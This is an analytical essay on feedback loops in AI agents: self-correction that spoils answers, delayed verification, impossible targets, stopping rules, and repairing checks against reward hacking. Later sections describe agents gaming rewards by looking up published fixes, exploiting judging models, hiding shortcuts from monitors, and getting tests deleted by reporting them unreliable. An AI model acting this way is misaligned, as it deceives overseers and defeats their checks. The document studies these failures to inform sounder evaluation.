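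How often models fix or spoil answers depends heavily on the set-up. For 500 arithmetic problems, Reitich showed Llama 3.2 the worked solutions of another model, Mistral. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In a programming experiment, Reitich asked a model to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, and 100 when it also received material written by another model.

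The rates also change from round to round. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models get worse at recognising correct answers in later rounds, so correct answers stay in the loop, where the model may break them. Overall, the model breaks more answers than it fixes.

Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, ran GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks with at most three rounds of correction. When they simply asked it to reconsider, it "oscillated" on 14.5% of the tasks, changing its answer and then changing it back. Their own system diagnoses the type of error, restores the earlier version if a revision looks worse, and stops once its estimate of the error has levelled off. It cut oscillation to 3.6% and reached 79.8% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for the best alternative and 58.4% with no correction.

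A single return to an earlier answer is weak evidence of oscillation, and three rounds are too few to show whether it would continue. Wu and colleagues also use "overshoot" loosely. In their example, a shop takes 20% off a price and then another 15%, which makes a total discount of 32%. The model first answers 35%, and when asked to reconsider it goes back to 35%. They call this a classic overshoot, but the model returned to its earlier mistake rather than going past the right answer.

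Wu and colleagues report that their system corrected 68.7% of the answers that were wrong at first. By Reitich's accounting, it must also have spoiled about 12% of the answers that were right at first to end at 79.8% accuracy, compared with about 18% for the plain request to reconsider. Keeping old versions and restoring them when a revision fails is worthwhile whether or not control theory describes the loop. But the system judges its revisions by its own estimate of the error, so it can also restore the wrong version.

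### Delayed verification among agents

Unlike these revision models, Itkin's model includes a delay. It describes groups of agents that keep discussing a claim during the time a verifier needs to read it and look up evidence.

Each agent's belief is a single number, and its error e is the distance from the truth. Some agents have access to verified evidence and never move from the truth. At every step each of the others

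- moves toward the beliefs of its neighbours,
- moves toward the truth in proportion to its error δ steps ago, and
- may feel a constant push away from the truth from faulty agents.

If influence between agents is mutual, the whole network splits into separate patterns of error, each of which follows

x(t+1) = ax(t) − βx(t−δ) + a constant

β is the strength of the verification, and a measures how slowly discussion alone would remove that pattern. As a approaches 1, discussion does almost nothing and the limit on β approaches 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)), as in the shower. When a is between 0 and 1 and the delay is two steps or more, quicker discussion raises the limit on β. At a delay of two steps, the limit is 0.618 if a is close to 1 and 0.78 if a is 0.5.

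This benefit assumes that the agents hear one another without delay. If their messages are as late as the verifier's, the strengths of discussion and verification add up and the total has to stay below the limit, so discussion alone can make the beliefs swing.

Even a stable group usually settles on something false if faulty agents keep pushing it. The remaining error doesn't depend on the delay. Stronger verification reduces this error up to the stability limit, but beyond that limit the group swings more and more widely.

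Itkin first tested the limit in a simulation that used no language models and capped the size of the verifier's corrections. For delays of one, two and three steps, lasting swings appeared at the first setting tested above the predicted limit. The settings were about 3% apart, so the simulation matches the prediction to within about 3%.

He then put language models into the loop. Three agents estimated the answers to eight numerical questions, and at each step a program gave every agent a suggested value:

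suggestion = current estimate − 0.5 × (old estimate − true answer)

The agents' instructions were to follow the suggestion and their peers and to use no outside knowledge. The old estimate was either the current one or the one from five steps earlier. A gain of 0.5 is well below the stability limit of 2 without delay, but well above the limit of 0.285 with a delay of five steps.

The delay raised the variability of Qwen3.6-35B's error from 0.055 to 0.265 of the scale set for each question. For five of the six models, the error varied more on average with the delay on all eight questions. The result for the sixth, Mistral-Nemo, was not statistically significant. With the delay, estimates clearly overshot the truth in both directions in at least 96% of runs for those five models and in 58% for Mistral-Nemo. Without the delay, this happened in at most 4% of runs.

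But the program had already calculated the delayed correction, and the agents had instructions to follow it. The experiment therefore shows that language models can pass such a correction along, not that they would produce one themselves. The runs were also too short to show lasting oscillation. Each recorded 22 states, and one full swing would take about 19 steps if the agents followed the suggestions exactly. Itkin says in his September revision that the results do not establish persistent oscillation. He also corrects an error in the original code, which had recorded every delay as one step too long, and notes that he had planned to compare only runs with enough movement, not all runs. Two models had no runs with enough movement when there was no delay.

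A larger experiment in September 2026 was closer to ordinary use. Three agents, all running a Qwen model, answered 400 factual questions while four fixed participants kept giving wrong answers. The verifier was the same model with a passage of evidence. It commented either on the current answers or on answers five steps old. Each run had 48 states.

This time the delay had no clear effect. On one set of questions the agents were right 59.8% of the time without the delay and 61.2% with it, and on the other 78.1% and 79.1%. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Itkin could not tell whether answers varied more with the delay, mainly because the agents often declined to answer. Depending on how those refusals are scored, the delay could have raised or lowered the variability. So the experiment doesn't show that delay is harmless. The strength of the verifier's influence is also unknown,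 and a weak correction would be stable even when it arrives five steps late.

### Which corrections add up

The threshold is proved for any loop that follows the equation, and some loops that include language models may come close. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems such as power grids and robots, in which a language model adjusts targets every few seconds or minutes while a conventional controller makes the fast adjustments. The errors in these systems are physical quantities, and the model's response time acts as a delay in the ordinary engineering sense. However, the survey offers only a template for a stability guarantee and identifies the lack of formal proofs as the field's central open problem.

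The equation describes a coding agent less well, because many of the agent's corrections don't accumulate. Turning a shower tap down twice cools the water twice. But once an agent has corrected a tax rate in a program to 20%, a late report of the old bug may make it set the rate to 20% again, which changes nothing. An instruction that names the right value can't overshoot it, however late it arrives, provided the right value hasn't changed. The suggestions in Itkin's numerical experiment did accumulate. If his program had given the agents the true answer, which was available to it, they could have gone straight to it.

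Other requests do add up when repeated. If a reviewer asks an agent to cut a manual by a third, and the agent then reads an older comment with the same request, it may cut another third and leave less than half of the manual. An agent that reads a late report of slow pages may add a second cache on top of one that already solved the problem. As in the shower example, the agent responds to a state that no longer exists and applies a correction twice. The shower's mathematics doesn't apply here, though, because nobody can say what β is for a cache.

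The mechanism alone justifies some of the old remedies. An agent can rerun the failing test before it acts on a report, just as the person in the shower can wait to feel the effect of the last adjustment. Reviewers can record which version they read, so the harness can discard comments on code that has since changed. They can also request a target length for a manual, such as 40 pages, instead of asking for it to be a third shorter.

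To calculate a safe gain for a deployed agent, someone would have to feed it reports of different ages, measure how much it changes in response to errors of different sizes, and check that the response is steady enough to fit an equation. Itkin imposed the equation in his numerical experiment and did not identify it in his factual one, so there is still no good evidence that agents in ordinary use follow it.

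## Loops that keep running without getting closer

Some loops fail to settle even when every report is fresh and every correction is moderate. The agent keeps editing, the score stays where it was or moves up and down, and the bill grows. Four conditions can produce such a log:

- No solution exists, because the requirements contradict one another.
- The target lies beyond anything the agent can change.
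- The loop reacts to noise, so it keeps correcting work that was fine.
- Nothing in the program limits how long the loop can run.

A missing limit lets a loop keep running, while the other conditions stop it from making progress, so one loop can easily have both problems. Each condition has its own test and its own fix.

| Condition | Test | Telling result | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
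| No solution | Drop one requirement at a time | The others become possible together | The requirements |
| Out of reach | Ask for one requirement alone | It still fails | The agent's powers, or the target |
| Noise | Score one unchanged version several times | Its scores vary as much as those of different versions | The measurement |
| No bound | Read the program and suppose the model never gives the answer that ends the loop | Nothing else ends it | The program |

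Testing for noise first makes sense because the tests for a contradiction and an unreachable target both rely on the score. Those two tests are less conclusive, since an agent can also fail at a job that is merely hard. To prove a job is impossible, somebody has to do the arithmetic or find the obstacle.

### Two speed limits that exclude each other

Tianbao Zhang (2026), in *Harness as an Asset*, gave a language model a problem with no solution. A self-driving car is travelling at 120 km/h when heavy rain cuts the range of its sensors to 30 metres, and the model has to choose the speed the car should reach in five seconds. The car must slow to 55 km/h or less to be able to stop within 30 metres. But to protect the traffic behind it, it can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared. This slows it by at most 36 km/h in five seconds, leaving it at 84 km/h or more.

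After each failed answer, a program added the error message to the prompt and the model tried again, for five tries in all. None of the 20 runs passed. The model usually answered 55, then 84, then 55 again, and each speed met one requirement but broke the other. Zhang counts all 20 runs as oscillation, though four of them included another speed, such as 70 or 110.

Smaller steps would stabilise a controller that overcorrects, but here they would lead to middle speeds such as 70, which break both requirements.

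The method of alternating projections, from optimisation, is a closer match. It looks for a point that two sets share by moving to the nearest point of one set, then to the nearest point of the other, and so on. With two ranges of numbers, it finds a common value if they overlap and otherwise alternates forever between their nearest ends, which here are 55 and 84. The model does the same as long as it answers each error message with the smallest change that fixes it, as it mostly did. The distance between the two values shows how far the requirements have to move. Braking at 3.6 metres per second squared would make 55 km/h possible, and sensors with a range of 70 metres would make 84 km/h possible.

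The model was GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and Zhang is an independent researcher who was comparing this simple loop with his own system. He also tested newer models on a harder problem, a chemical reactor with seven requirements. Meeting both the yield and purity requirements takes at least 157 seconds in the reactor, but a third requirement limits the time to 120 seconds. Any two of the three can be met together. Claude Haiku 4.5 could call a program that checked each design, and in all 20 runs it went back and forth between yield and purity until it reached the limit of eight steps. With the same program and extended thinking, Claude Opus 4 named the three conflicting requirements in all 20 runs, but it never did so without the program.

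Both models date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones. The result still suggests that an accurate check isn't enough if the model treats every failure as one more thing to fix.

Zhang's own system locks each requirement once the work meets it, so later changes can't break it. This helps when a solution exists, but if the requirements contradict one another, the agent gets stuck instead of alternating between them. The system therefore also needs a way to declare a contradiction, and it declared one in all 20 runs of the car problem.

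### A heater at full power

No engineer could have met the car's requirements, but often a target is possible in principle and still out of reach for the agent or machine that has to meet it. Control engineers ran into this problem in controllers with an integral term, which adds up the error over time. They use this term because a controller that responds only to the current error can leave part of it uncorrected, as in Phillips's model of public spending. But if the machine is already doing all it can, the error persists and the sum keeps growing. This is called integral windup, and it leaves the controller acting on the accumulated error even after the obstacle goes away.

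Suppose a controller requests

heating = 2 × error + S

where the error is the target temperature minus the room's, and S grows by 0.4 × error at each step. The heater can supply at most 10 degrees of heating. At each step the room moves a fifth of the way toward the temperature it would eventually reach, which is 15 degrees plus the heating, or 5 degrees plus the heating if a window is open. The target is 20 degrees.

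With the window open, the heater runs at full power and the room stays at 15 degrees. The error is 5, so S grows by 2 per step. If S starts at 5, it reaches 45 after 20 steps. After somebody closes the window, the room passes 20 degrees on the fourth step, but the controller's command is still 47 degrees of heating. The controller keeps the heater at full power for 23 steps in all, and the room climbs to 24.9 degrees.

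The simplest remedy is to stop adding to S while the heater is at its limit. S then stays at 5, and the room overshoots by 0.2 degrees. Another remedy, back-calculation, reduces S by a share of whatever the heater could not deliver. With this example's numbers, the rule in *DiffLoop* (2021) becomes

new S = S + 0.4 × error + b × (actual heating − requested heating)

With b = 0.4, S again stays at 5 while the window is open, and the overshoot is 0.4 degrees.

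*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a simulated building whose heating is off for eight hours at night while its controller keeps running. The temperature overshot by more than 6 degrees without protection, but by less than half a degree with back-calculation or with the controller switched off overnight. The drawback of freezing the sum is that the controller may switch rapidly in and out of the frozen state, according to *On the equivalence of proportional-integral and proportional-resonant controllers with anti-windup* (2016).

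These remedies prevent the overshoot once the window is closed, but they don't warm the room while the window is open. Somebody still has to notice that the heater has been at full power for hours.

### A web page that could not score 100

*Knowing When to Stop* (Li, 2026), an article on the site of the venture capital firm a16z, describes an informal test of an agent with an unreachable target. Li gave Claude Code a deliberately bad web page and asked for a score of 100 on Lighthouse, a tool that rates web pages. An artificial 2.2-second delay in serving the page, which the agent couldn't remove, capped the score at about 89. Without the delay, the agent had reached 98 on its first try for $0.35.

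With the delay, the first $1.40 raised the score from 26 to 89. The remaining $2.84, two-thirds of the bill, didn't improve it. Around the fifth try the agent correctly concluded that the delay made the goal impossible, but the model judging the loop sent it back 14 times. The judging model can't run anything itself, which may be why it kept sending the agent back. This was a single run, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

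The transcript grew throughout, and each turn took more computation than the one before. If every turn adds the same amount of text and the model rereads all of it, doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total reading. This growth resembles windup only in that something accumulates while the target is out of reach. In the heater, S is a number that sets how strongly the controller acts, and errors in the other direction reduce it. No mechanism makes a longer transcript produce larger edits, and a later success doesn't cancel the failures recorded earlier in it.

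The heater's remedy doesn't work as well for agents. An engineer can discard what S gained while the heater was at its limit, because that amount recorded only how long the heater had been unable to keep up. Li's transcript contained the diagnosis, so an agent that restarted without it would have had to work out the problem again. To test for real windup in an agent, somebody would have to remove the delay partway through such a run and see whether the agent kept making drastic changes that the page no longer needed.

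### Deming's funnel

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel and a marble to show that corrections can make results worse even when the target is within reach. The funnel stands over a mark on a table, and each marble dropped through it stops a random distance from the mark. After each drop, the operator measures the miss and moves the funnel the same distance in the opposite direction.

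Along one direction, let f be the funnel's position relative to the mark, and let n be the random part of a drop, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The marble lands at f + n, so after the correction

new f = f − (f + n) = −n

The next marble therefore lands at its own random deviation minus the previous one. The two deviations are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ². The operator's corrections have doubled the variance, which would have been σ² if she had left the funnel over the mark.

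Smaller corrections do less harm. If she corrects by a fraction k of each miss, the loop is the thermostat with noise added, and the variance settles at

2σ²/(2 − k)

In Deming's funnel experiment, an operator who moves the funnel to correct a fraction k of each miss gets a long-run variance of 1.33σ² for k = 0.5 and 1.05σ² for k = 0.1, compared with σ² if the funnel stays fixed. Leaving the funnel alone is best only if it starts over the mark and stays there. If somebody bumps the table, an operator who never adjusts the funnel will keep missing by the same amount on average.

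In an agent loop, the noise is often in the check rather than the work. For example, a judging model may give the same essay a 7 on one reading and an 8 on the next. In the funnel's terms, work that was exactly right would stay right if left alone, but full corrections would give its error a variance of σ². These figures apply only where errors and corrections have a measurable size, but in any loop, an edit made in response to a chance failure changes something that didn't need changing.

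### Agents that find a good answer and leave it

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to design drones that would survive a mission. An agent decides how strongly to protect each of seven parts, tests designs on 200 drones in up to ten batches, and then submits one design for a fleet of 1,000. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives the drone away to the enemy, so the best antenna protection setting is 5 or lower. In 9.7% of 504 sessions, the agent found such a setting but submitted a design with the antenna set to 10 or more. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 70% survival at a setting of 5 but went back to 10.

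Noise could easily cause this. If an agent divides its drones evenly, each batch has 20, and a design with a true survival rate of 70% will score below 60% or above 80% in about 22% of batches. A good design can then look worse than a poor one. Chen and colleagues instead emphasise weak causal reasoning, since an agent that hasn't worked out why a weak antenna helps has little reason to keep it. Both explanations may be right. Drift was less common than the opposite fault, exploring too little. In 74.4% of sessions, the agent tried no more than two values for at least one part.

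*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026), from Massachusetts General Hospital, compares two remedies for a similar problem in a system of agents that repeatedly revised its own instructions for detecting symptoms. According to the group's own account, CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the share of true cases the system detected swung between 100% and zero from one revision to another. The swings were worst for the rarest symptom, brain fog from long COVID, which had a prevalence of 3%. For that symptom, the system reached 95% accuracy while detecting no cases, below the 97% it would have scored by always answering "no".

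A rare symptom also makes the score noisy. Among 100 patients, only about three would have brain fog, so a single changed answer would move the detection rate by about 33 percentage points.

The first remedy was a guiding agent that intervened when the process went wrong. This made the swings larger, because when the system became too cautious, the agent pushed it to report more cases and it overshot. The second was a selector agent that picked the best version after the revisions ended. This prevented the collapse, and the chosen versions beat word lists compiled by experts by 7% for chest pain and 331% for brain fog. If the maximum score was 100%, the brain fog list scored at most about 23%, so it was a weak baseline.

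CLAI concludes that people shouldn't try to steer a chaotic process. Three symptoms and one kind of guiding agent are too little evidence for that conclusion, and the agent may have corrected too strongly. Choosing a version afterwards also works only if the process has produced a good one.

*SelfOp* (2026) describes a decline with a different cause. An optimiser kept revising security agents' written instructions, and the agents' success rate peaked at 50% on the sixth step before falling to the low 40s. The optimiser had added guidance that repeated existing instructions, which diluted the ones that had worked. After the researchers added labels showing which lessons the instructions already covered, the success rate reached 62.5% on step 11. Keeping the best version would have preserved the 50% success rate but missed the later gain.

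### Programs without a limit

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched public code for infinite agentic loops, which they define as feedback paths that can keep triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective stopping condition. An exit that depends on the model's answer doesn't count as effective, because the model may never give the answer that triggers the exit.

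Their tool reads source code without running it. It translates programs built with eight agent frameworks into a common form and maps which steps can trigger which others. It looks for cycles that cost money or add to stored text on each pass, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. The tool found 340 candidates in 6,549 repositories. A language model narrowed these down to 74, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects (0.7% of the repositories). The true share is higher, since the reviewers found seven more cases among the alerts from two simpler methods.

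"Confirmed" means that the reviewers found an unbounded cycle in the code. They didn't observe these programs running forever, and most runs probably end normally.

None of the 68 cases had a strong limit on the loop. Retries depended on a tool's result in 28 cases, stopping depended on the model's output in 26, and 23 had no proper exit, with some cases having more than one of these causes. One program keeps asking a model for a plan until it can parse the answer, and it ignores parsing errors. When the model returns an empty answer, a virtual assistant published by Nvidia adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again, so the conversation gets longer with each failure. A limit can also be in the wrong place, such as a cap on the turns in one agent's run when an outer loop keeps starting new runs.

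A standard way to prove that a loop ends is to find a whole number that can't fall below zero and that drops on every pass. The same method works for agents. The number of attempts left meets these conditions if the program counts it down, but the number of failing tests doesn't, because an edit can raise it.

### Stopping rules and their mistakes

A limit on steps or spending guarantees that a loop will end, provided each step can run only for a limited time. Applying the limit requires no judgement about the work. Hou and colleagues recommend limits on turns, retries, time and stored history, and default budgets built into the frameworks. Choosing the limit is harder. Suppose one job in five is impossible, and each attempt at any other job succeeds half the time. After five failures, the probability that the job is impossible is 89%. But if attempts at the possible jobs succeed only a tenth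 of the time, the probability after five failures is only 30%. A limit of five tries would therefore suit the easier jobs but cut off many of the harder ones.

The loop can instead stop when several tries in a row bring no improvement. This rule would have saved Li most of the wasted money, but it also ends jobs that show no progress until the last piece is in place, such as a program that won't compile until its final file exists. Noise can cause the opposite mistake, because random changes in the score can look like progress. Even if 20 versions are equally good, random differences in their scores will produce a new best 3.6 times on average, counting the first version. The loop should also compare each version with all the earlier ones, because a model that alternates between 55 and 84 never gives the same answer twice in a row.

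A dead zone makes the loop ignore small differences. *Allostatic Control Systems* (Nguy, 2026) uses a version in which a signal of size δ or less changes nothing, and a larger one causes a correction proportional to the excess over δ, up to a cap. An agent described in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) adopted a similar rule while improving prompts. It re-ran its best candidate, got a score 4.2 points lower, and decided to trust only consistent improvements of 3 to 5 points.

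A dead zone rejects some real gains along with the noise. If scores have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, a change that does nothing will beat the old score half the time, but will beat it by 4 points only 8% of the time. A change that really adds 2 points will clear a 4-point threshold only 24% of the time. Averaging four runs of each version halves the noise. A 2-point threshold then keeps false acceptances at 8% and accepts the real gain half the time, but requires four times as many runs.

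Waiting for more evidence can also do harm if conditions change in the meantime. In Nguy's simulation, a controller that waited for enough outcomes before moving its target had 1.51% higher costs than one that used the latest available evidence. The waiting controller's corrections often took effect after the environment had changed again.

Keeping the best version so far is easy and limits the damage from drift, whatever the cause, though that version's score will somewhat overstate its quality. The rule doesn't end the loop, and it works only for actions that can be undone, such as edits to drafts and prompts, not for sent emails.

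Li's run would have ended after about five tries if "impossible" had been an accepted answer. Telling a model that it can give this answer can make a large difference. In a version of Zhang's car problem with no retries, GPT-4o recognised the contradiction in 27 of 30 runs when the prompt told it to check for one, and in none when it didn't. But an agent may also give up on work that is only difficult, and its claim that a task is impossible is as unreliable as its reports of progress. Zhang's system never wrongly gave up on a solvable version of the car problem, but its first answer was right in all 20 runs, so they didn't test whether it would give up after failed attempts.

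The loop can require evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's word. For the car, anyone can check the arithmetic using only the two speed limits. For Li's page, the harness could have served a one-sentence page with the same delay. If even that scored below 100, the fault would almost certainly lie outside Li's page. When no such test is available, the loop can stop and pass the question to a person. Sending the agent back to an impossible job can also lead it to cheat, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face.

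## When the check and the agent change each other

When developers catch an agent cheating, they usually repair the check and run the agent again. The agent may then find a way around the repaired check, which leads to another repair. These repairs form a second feedback loop around the agent's own, and this outer loop can also converge on the wrong result or never converge.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a loop of this kind, which Xiaomi ran before training the model. In early experiments the model tended to game its rewards, and coding agents repairing a published program could pass by finding the published fix. Xiaomi removed leaked solutions from the training environments, then used a "hack agent" to look for remaining exploits. The developers fixed the exploits it found and reran it until it found none in any environment.

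This process is sure to end if the hack agent can find only a limited number of exploits and every repair removes at least one without adding another. But a repair can create a new exploit, and one that the hack agent misses may still turn up in training. If the hack agent has a 1% chance of finding an exploit on each attempt, it has a 37% chance of missing it in all 100 attempts. A model that is no better at finding the exploit would still find it about 1,000 times in 100,000 training attempts. The MiMo developers therefore had good reason to also keep auditing during training.

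### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when a similar process converges in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They study a model whose owner keeps retraining it on data that its previous version has influenced. For example, a bank may use a model to score loan applicants. Applicants learn what raises their scores and adapt, the bank retrains the model on the new applications, and the applicants adapt again. The scoring model is the check here, and Lucas's critique applies again each time the bank retrains it.

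In the simplest case, the model is a single number θ, and the data react to it in proportion:

new θ = μ + ε × old θ

Here μ is the value the data would give if they ignored the model, and ε is the strength of their reaction. Retraining leaves θ unchanged at θ* = μ/(1 − ε). Subtracting θ* from both sides gives

new θ − θ* = ε × (old θ − θ*)

Each round multiplies the distance from θ* by ε, so the process converges from any starting point only if ε is between −1 and 1. A thermostat with a gain of 1 − ε behaves the same way. If ε is below −1, the swings grow, and if it is above 1, θ moves further and further from θ* in one direction. At exactly 1, θ rises by μ every round, so there is no resting point unless μ is zero.

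Suppose the police forecast next month's crimes in a district by last month's total, and send patrols in proportion to the forecast. If patrols deter crime, ε is negative. With μ = 90 and ε = −0.5, the forecasts might run 100, 40, 70, 55, 62.5 and settle at 60. But more patrols may also record more crime, which makes ε positive, an effect Manheim (2019) describes in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. With μ = 30 and ε = 0.5, the forecasts run 100, 80, 70, 65 and also settle at 60. Once they settle, every forecast is correct, although the police would have recorded only 30 crimes without the extra patrols.

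For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ is the least curvature of the model's error, and β is the fastest that the slope of the error can change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the limit is 1, as in the simple case. The theorem needs all of its assumptions, because dropping any one of them allows an example in which retraining never settles. A loop that breaks an assumption may still converge, but this is not guaranteed, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026).

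Perdomo and colleagues tested repeated retraining on 18,357 loan records, with simulated applicants who could alter three of the ten features the bank saw. The model settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly, but not when they reacted strongly. The applicants' reactions followed a formula, so the experiment tests the theory but doesn't show how a bank's real customers would behave.

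A stable model is also not necessarily the most accurate. In another of their examples, the model predicts the toss of a coin whose bias shifts toward the prediction. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, retraining settles at 0.27, but the error is lowest at 0.4, because more extreme predictions push the coin toward one side and make it easier to predict. A bank could improve its accuracy in the same way by charging risky customers so much interest that they default, so even the most accurate model may be bad for the people it scores.

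### Why the threshold doesn't transfer to agents

The theorem assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small reaction. An agent may break this assumption by switching to a completely different loophole when one is closed. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the model's setting is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then moves the setting between 1 and 0 forever, because no setting predicts the outcome it causes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also warns that retraining can quickly become unstable when the reaction isn't continuous.

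Weak reactions don't guarantee convergence either if the side that adapts always goes to an extreme. In one counterexample, θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the error is a straight line. Its lowest point is always at one end, so retraining jumps between −1 and 1 however small ε is. The teacher who gave all her hours to test preparation for a tiny bonus went to an extreme in the same way.

The theorem also assumes that the same model always gets the same reaction. This is reasonable for a run-time loop, because each run can start afresh. In a training loop the agent changes, so restoring an earlier check doesn't bring back the behaviour it used to produce. The mechanism still applies to agents, in that a repair is more likely to last if it provokes only a small change in behaviour. But nobody can calculate a limit on ε for a coding agent.

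### Two players who circle each other

A loan applicant who wants a better score may still intend to repay, so the applicant's goals can partly match the lender's. The process is harder to stabilise when the two sides have exactly opposite goals. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) studied this case in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*. Generative adversarial networks are systems that train two neural networks against each other. One generates fake images and the other learns to tell them from real ones, so the second is a check that changes as the first does.

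In the simplest such game, one player chooses x to make the payoff xy small, and the other chooses y to make it large. Suppose a reviewer can look closely at either security or documentation, and an agent saves effort by neglecting one of them. Let x be how far the reviewer's attention leans toward security, and y how far the agent leans toward neglecting documentation. When both are positive, the agent gains because the reviewer is looking in the wrong place. The reviewer then shifts toward documentation, the agent starts to neglect security instead, and the reviewer moves back.

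The balanced point is x = y = 0. If both players take a step of size η at the same time, each following the slope of the payoff, then

- new x = x − ηy
- new y = y + ηx

Squaring both and adding them gives

new x² + new y² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the balanced point by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, over 100 steps. The players spiral outward around the balanced point, completing a lap about every 63 steps.

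A controller that overcorrects will settle if its gain is low enough, but here a smaller step only slows the growth in distance. With η = 0.01, the distance still grows by 3% per lap, compared with 37% at η = 0.1. If the players take turns, the distance stays bounded, but they keep circling.

Gidel and colleagues recommend extrapolation as the remedy. Each player works out where both would be after an ordinary step, then steps from its original position using the slope at the predicted one. In this game, each step then multiplies the squared distance from the balanced point by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is less than 1 for any η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, 100 steps reduce the distance to 61% of its starting value. Averaging all past positions also works if the players take turns, because the average approaches the balanced point even though the players keep circling it.

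The game is a special case because neither player is penalised for moving far from the middle. If each player incurs a penalty of c/2 times the square of its own position, ordinary simultaneous steps converge whenever η < 2c/(1 + c²). With c = 0.1 the limit is about 0.2, so even this small penalty stops the spiral at η = 0.1.

The reviewer's problem only resembles this game at best, since neither side follows a slope in fixed steps. The problem also ends if the agent can do both parts of the job well and gains nothing by neglecting either. But the game does suggest that anyone repairing a check should add tests without dropping the old ones. If the reviewer always checks both security and documentation, the agent can't go back to neglecting whichever one the reviewer has stopped checking.

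Agents can also game a predictable rule for repairing checks. Manheim gives the example of Enron, which knew the rule the market used to set electricity prices and could therefore legally influence those prices through planned maintenance. Similarly, if a team deletes any test that its agents report as unreliable, an agent can get rid of a test by reporting it.

### "The Verification Horizon"

On this second loop, Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) makes the strong claim in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward function stays effective as an agent becomes more capable, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks. The team wants checks that are practical to run at the scale of training, true to what people want and hard to exploit, but finds that most have only two of these qualities. Tests are practical at that scale and fairly hard to exploit, but cover little of what people want.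 Judging models are also practical and cover more, but a stronger agent can exploit them. Human experts would make good judges, but there aren't enough of them.

The team tried four kinds of check in training:

| Check | Task | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, plus a monitor of the agent's actions | Fixing bugs | Agents looked up the published fix | Passes without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5% |
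| A judge that sees the page in use in a browser | Building web pages | Judges that saw only code and screenshots rewarded longer code | Score in an internal human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
| Replies from users | Everyday programming | Only 3.5% of replies were positive | Score on an internal benchmark was 28.1%, against 14.8% with ordinary fine-tuning |
| An agent that inspects the whole program | Writing programs from a description | It sometimes fixed bugs before grading the code | Training on the programs it approved gave a score of 23.5, against 21.6 for a random selection |

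Only the monitor changed along with the model. It recorded every command, edit and web access, and penalised attempts that matched a list of known shortcuts, such as searching for the original fix. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent looked through new attempts for shortcuts that weren't on the list, and the team added those that recurred. With the monitor, 0.56% of attempts passed by using a detected shortcut, compared with 28.57% without it.

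The overall pass rate, counting both kinds of pass, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. Anyone who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. The measured improvement depends on the monitor's judgement, because the team used it both to train the model and to count the shortcuts. A new shortcut that the monitor missed would count as a clean pass. Penalising behaviour that a monitor detects can also teach a model to hide it rather than stop it. An audit by people who had no part in the training would be better evidence.

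The results also leave the main claim largely untested. The team compared a monitor that it kept updating with no monitor, so the comparison can't show how much the updates contributed. A fixed list of shortcuts might have done nearly as well. Several of the benchmarks and some of the models are internal to Alibaba, which makes the results hard for outsiders to repeat.

Repairs can also make a check worse. In one experiment, the team revised its instructions to the inspecting agent several times and measured how often the agent picked the best of up to four programs. The rate rose from 57.9% with the first revised version to 67.4% with the fourth, then fell to 59.6% with the fifth, which added more rules and prohibitions. The team knew to go back to the fourth version because it had the original test suites to compare against. Someone repairing a check without such a reference might not notice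 the decline.

### Does every fixed check fail in the end?

*The Verification Horizon* assumes that every check is only a proxy for what people want. This is true of most software, but some goals can be specified completely. Manheim cites a program that returned an empty list because an empty list counts as sorted. If the specification also requires the output to contain exactly the items in the input, any program that meets it sorts the list. The owner may still have to specify a time limit, but she won't have to keep repairing the definition of sorting as agents become more capable.

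In a footnote, the Qwen team appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it sorts correctly. But a check doesn't have to decide every case if it requires the agent to supply a proof that its program is correct, and rejects the program if the proof fails. Such a check rejects some correct programs, because the agent may not find a proof, but as long as the proof checker is sound, it never accepts an incorrect one, however capable the agent is. The team's claim therefore doesn't apply to a formally specified task, provided that the specification captures the whole goal and the agent can't tamper with the checker.

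The team's next premise is that people can't fully state what they want in advance. This is convincing for an online shop or a website, where customers often discover a requirement only when they see it broken. On the Hugging Face page for *The Verification Horizon*, a reply apparently written by one of the team adds that each exploit is useful because it reveals something people wanted but had never put into words. That is a good reason to study exploits before fixing them, but it doesn't show that the repairs must go on forever, since a narrow job might have only a few unstated requirements.

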